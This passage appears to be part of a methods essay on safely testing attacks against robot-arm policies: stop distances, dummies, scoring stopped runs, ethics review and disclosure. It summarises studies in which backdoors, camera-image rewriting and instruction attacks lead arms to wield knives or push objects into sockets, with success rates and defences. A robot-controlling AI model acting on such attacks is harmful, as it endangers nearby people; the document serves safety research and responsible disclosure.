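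**An emergency stop** ends a run that has gone wrong, but someone has to press it. Suppose the operator takes 0.7 seconds to notice the problem and press the button, the system takes another 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then slows evenly to a halt in 0.3 seconds.

| Speed of the knife | Distance travelled before it stops |
|---|---|
| 5 cm per second | 5 cm |
| 25 cm per second | 24 cm |
| 1 m per second | 95 cm |

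At the highest speed, the knife could cross the arm's whole half-metre reach before the stop took effect, so a hand-operated button can't protect someone already within reach. The team should also check beforehand whether the gripper holds or drops its tool when the power goes off. As Tsai and colleagues point out, a robot that abandons a task while carrying something still has to make the load safe.

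An operator can catch problems that no sensor covers, such as a loose cable. Puthumanaillam and colleagues kept an operator near their small SO-100 arm to stop it if it left the workspace, hit the table or attempted an unsafe motion. The first two conditions are easy to apply, but "unsafe motion" requires more judgement. A knife test could replace it with a line on the table that the tip must not cross. Hawkins and colleagues warn that safety arguments relying on people must account for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Someone who has watched a hundred harmless runs will probably react more slowly to the next one, so operators should work short shifts and have an automatic stop as a backup.

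**A small arm** has a shorter reach and less mass, which lowers the risk of bruises and crushed fingers. It lowers the risk from a knife much less, because a knife can cut at low force. *RoboSafe* (2025), a study of a program that blocks hazardous actions, includes a trial in which a desktop myCobot arm picks up a knife and, without the program, swings it about. The arm's small size doesn't make that trial safe for someone with a hand on the same desk.

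**An isolated network** keeps outsiders from commanding the robot and keeps the attack from affecting other machines. Huang and colleagues controlled their arm through the first version of the Robot Operating System, which has no built-in check on who sends a command, so any computer that can reach such a robot over the network can try to move it. Attack software that rewrites camera images could also reach a second robot by mistake.

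**The dummy** may have to work for two different sensors. It has to look like a person to the policy's camera, while a laser scanner responds mainly to how much light its surface reflects. Memmesheimer and colleagues describe a standard for driverless trucks that represents standing and lying people with cylinders reflecting only 2% to 6% of the light. A scanner may detect a shiny white shop mannequin much more easily than a person in dark clothes, so an arm that stops for the mannequin might not stop for a person.

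### Scoring a run that someone stopped

Precautions can change the result a team is trying to measure. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* notes that an industrial arm may clip or reject commands beyond its limits, or respond with a protective stop. If the attacked policy commands 80 centimetres a second and the controller allows 25, the knife may never reach the dummy. The team should log both the movement the policy commanded, which shows what the attack did to the policy, and the movement the arm made, which shows what the whole machine would have done to a person.

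An early stop is harder to deal with because the team can't know how the run would have ended. Suppose that in 40 live attacked runs, the foam knife comes within 20 centimetres of the dummy in 9, and a nervous operator stops 5 others before they get that close. The approach rate is 22.5% if none of the stopped runs would have come that close and 35% if all of them would have. Dropping the five stopped runs gives 26%, but this assumes that the operator stopped runs at random. The team should report the whole range unless it fixed a rule beforehand for deciding which stopped runs "would have reached the person".

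If a replay of stored commands is stopped early, the file still contains the rest of the path, so the team can calculate how close the knife would have come.

A live policy leaves no such file, but the method used by Chen and colleagues can be used instead. In each simulated run, they mark when the arm engages with the task, when it commits, and when it completes the hazardous act. The arm commits when it, or the object it is moving, enters a region where the harm is imminent, such as the space just around a power socket. They define that region in advance for each task, and an arm can count as committed without a secure grip on the object.

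Which event is counted makes a large difference. When the instruction was to push an object into a power outlet, the policy π0 committed in 80% of simulated runs but completed the act in 44%. Counting only completed acts would have missed almost half of the dangerous runs. It would also have made the policy NORA look slightly safer than VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%), although NORA committed much more often (62% against 46%). NORA's completion rate was lower because it failed more often after committing.

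A knife test could do the same by putting the scoring line farther from the dummy than the stopping line. For example, a run might count as committed when the knife tip comes within 30 centimetres of the dummy after moving toward it for half a second, and an automatic stop would trigger at 15 centimetres. At 25 centimetres a second, with the reaction and braking times above, the knife would halt about 9 centimetres short of the dummy, and the tracking system would already have scored the run.

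Some committed runs would have turned back by themselves, so the commitment rate overstates the contact rate. A team using a foam knife and a dummy can measure the difference by switching off the automatic stop at 15 centimetres, keeping everyone behind the barrier, and letting 20 committed runs continue to the end. If 15 of them touch the dummy, the team can estimate that about three quarters of committed runs end in contact. With a steel blade and a real person, someone would have to stop every one of those runs, so the substitutes provide better evidence on this point.

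The scoring rule also has to suit the outcome being tested. Puthumanaillam and colleagues count a safety stop as a failure of both the original task and the attacker's task, unless the objects were already in the right final position. This is cautious when the attack has to leave a bowl on a particular plate, because a stop can only lower the attack's reported success rate. In a knife test, the same rule would record the most alarming runs as harmless. Tsai and colleagues instead recommend reporting any outside intervention as a rescue, which keeps those runs visible in the results.

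### What published studies report

Few of these experiments come with a full account of their precautions.

| Study | What the real arm handled | Precautions described |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Imitation hazards, including a mannequin and an unpowered socket | Substitutes, fixed workspace, supervisor with an emergency stop |
| Puthumanaillam and colleagues | Ordinary tabletop objects | Operator with stated reasons to stop |
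| *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* | A toy for a person, water for a toxic liquid | Substitutes |
| *PASA-KV* | Tabletop tasks | Trials limited to a fixed set of tasks |
| *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* | Screws and solder wire | None |
| Huang and colleagues | A knife near a person | None |
| *RoboSafe* | A knife, and a wooden cube above "a lying person" | None |

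Seven studies are too few to estimate a rate for the field, and a team may take precautions without writing them down. The paper on backdoors is a short workshop paper with little room for such details. Still, it is worrying that the two studies in the table that put a knife in the gripper describe no precautions. Zhang and colleagues also got a real arm to pick up a knife, and their section on those trials doesn't mention precautions either. In *RoboSafe*, the "person" lies on the platform of a desktop arm and is presumably a small figure, but the text doesn't confirm this, although one sentence would have been enough.

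### Ethics review and disclosure

Anyone within reach of an arm that someone is trying to misdirect is in effect a subject of the experiment, even if they belong to the team. A student may find it hard to refuse a supervisor who needs someone to stand beside the robot. Universities normally send research on people to an ethics board, which weighs the risk against the knowledge gained and checks that participants can refuse. Huang and colleagues don't mention such a review.

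A board should also ask whether the team could get the same evidence without a bystander. For a replay it could, so the board has no good reason to approve one. A study of how people react to a misbehaving arm would have a better reason to include people, but it would still need a harmless tool, a low speed, a safety function that doesn't depend on the policy, and participants who know the arm may move toward them.

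Disclosure is less straightforward than in ordinary software, where researchers usually tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair (often 90 days) and then publish. In the knife trial, it isn't obvious who the maker would be, because the team had trained ACT on its own data and the UR3 carried out its commands correctly. The practice makes more sense for a robot that a company sells with its policy installed, or for a public model that many companies adapt. Huang and colleagues don't describe contacting anyone.

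A maker also can't repair a neural network by correcting one faulty line of code, so a report is more useful if it includes a tested defence. Puthumanaillam and colleagues tried several defences on π0.5 in simulation. Correcting the spelling of each instruction cut the attack's success rate from 95.1% to 31.8%. Replacing each instruction with the closest one on a list of approved tasks cut it to 7.4%, while the policy kept 94.2% of its normal success. A company whose robot does a fixed set of jobs could add such a list without retraining the policy. The list would be less help for a household robot meant to accept any request.

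Researchers also have to decide what to release. *PASA-KV* states that any public release of its attack materials should follow a review for responsible disclosure and misuse. The stored commands from a knife replay are of little use to an attacker, because they describe one arm's path in one room, but they would let other researchers check the result. A pattern that anyone can print and use against a popular public model is more dangerous. A team can publish the stored commands immediately and hold back the pattern until the model's developers have had time to respond.
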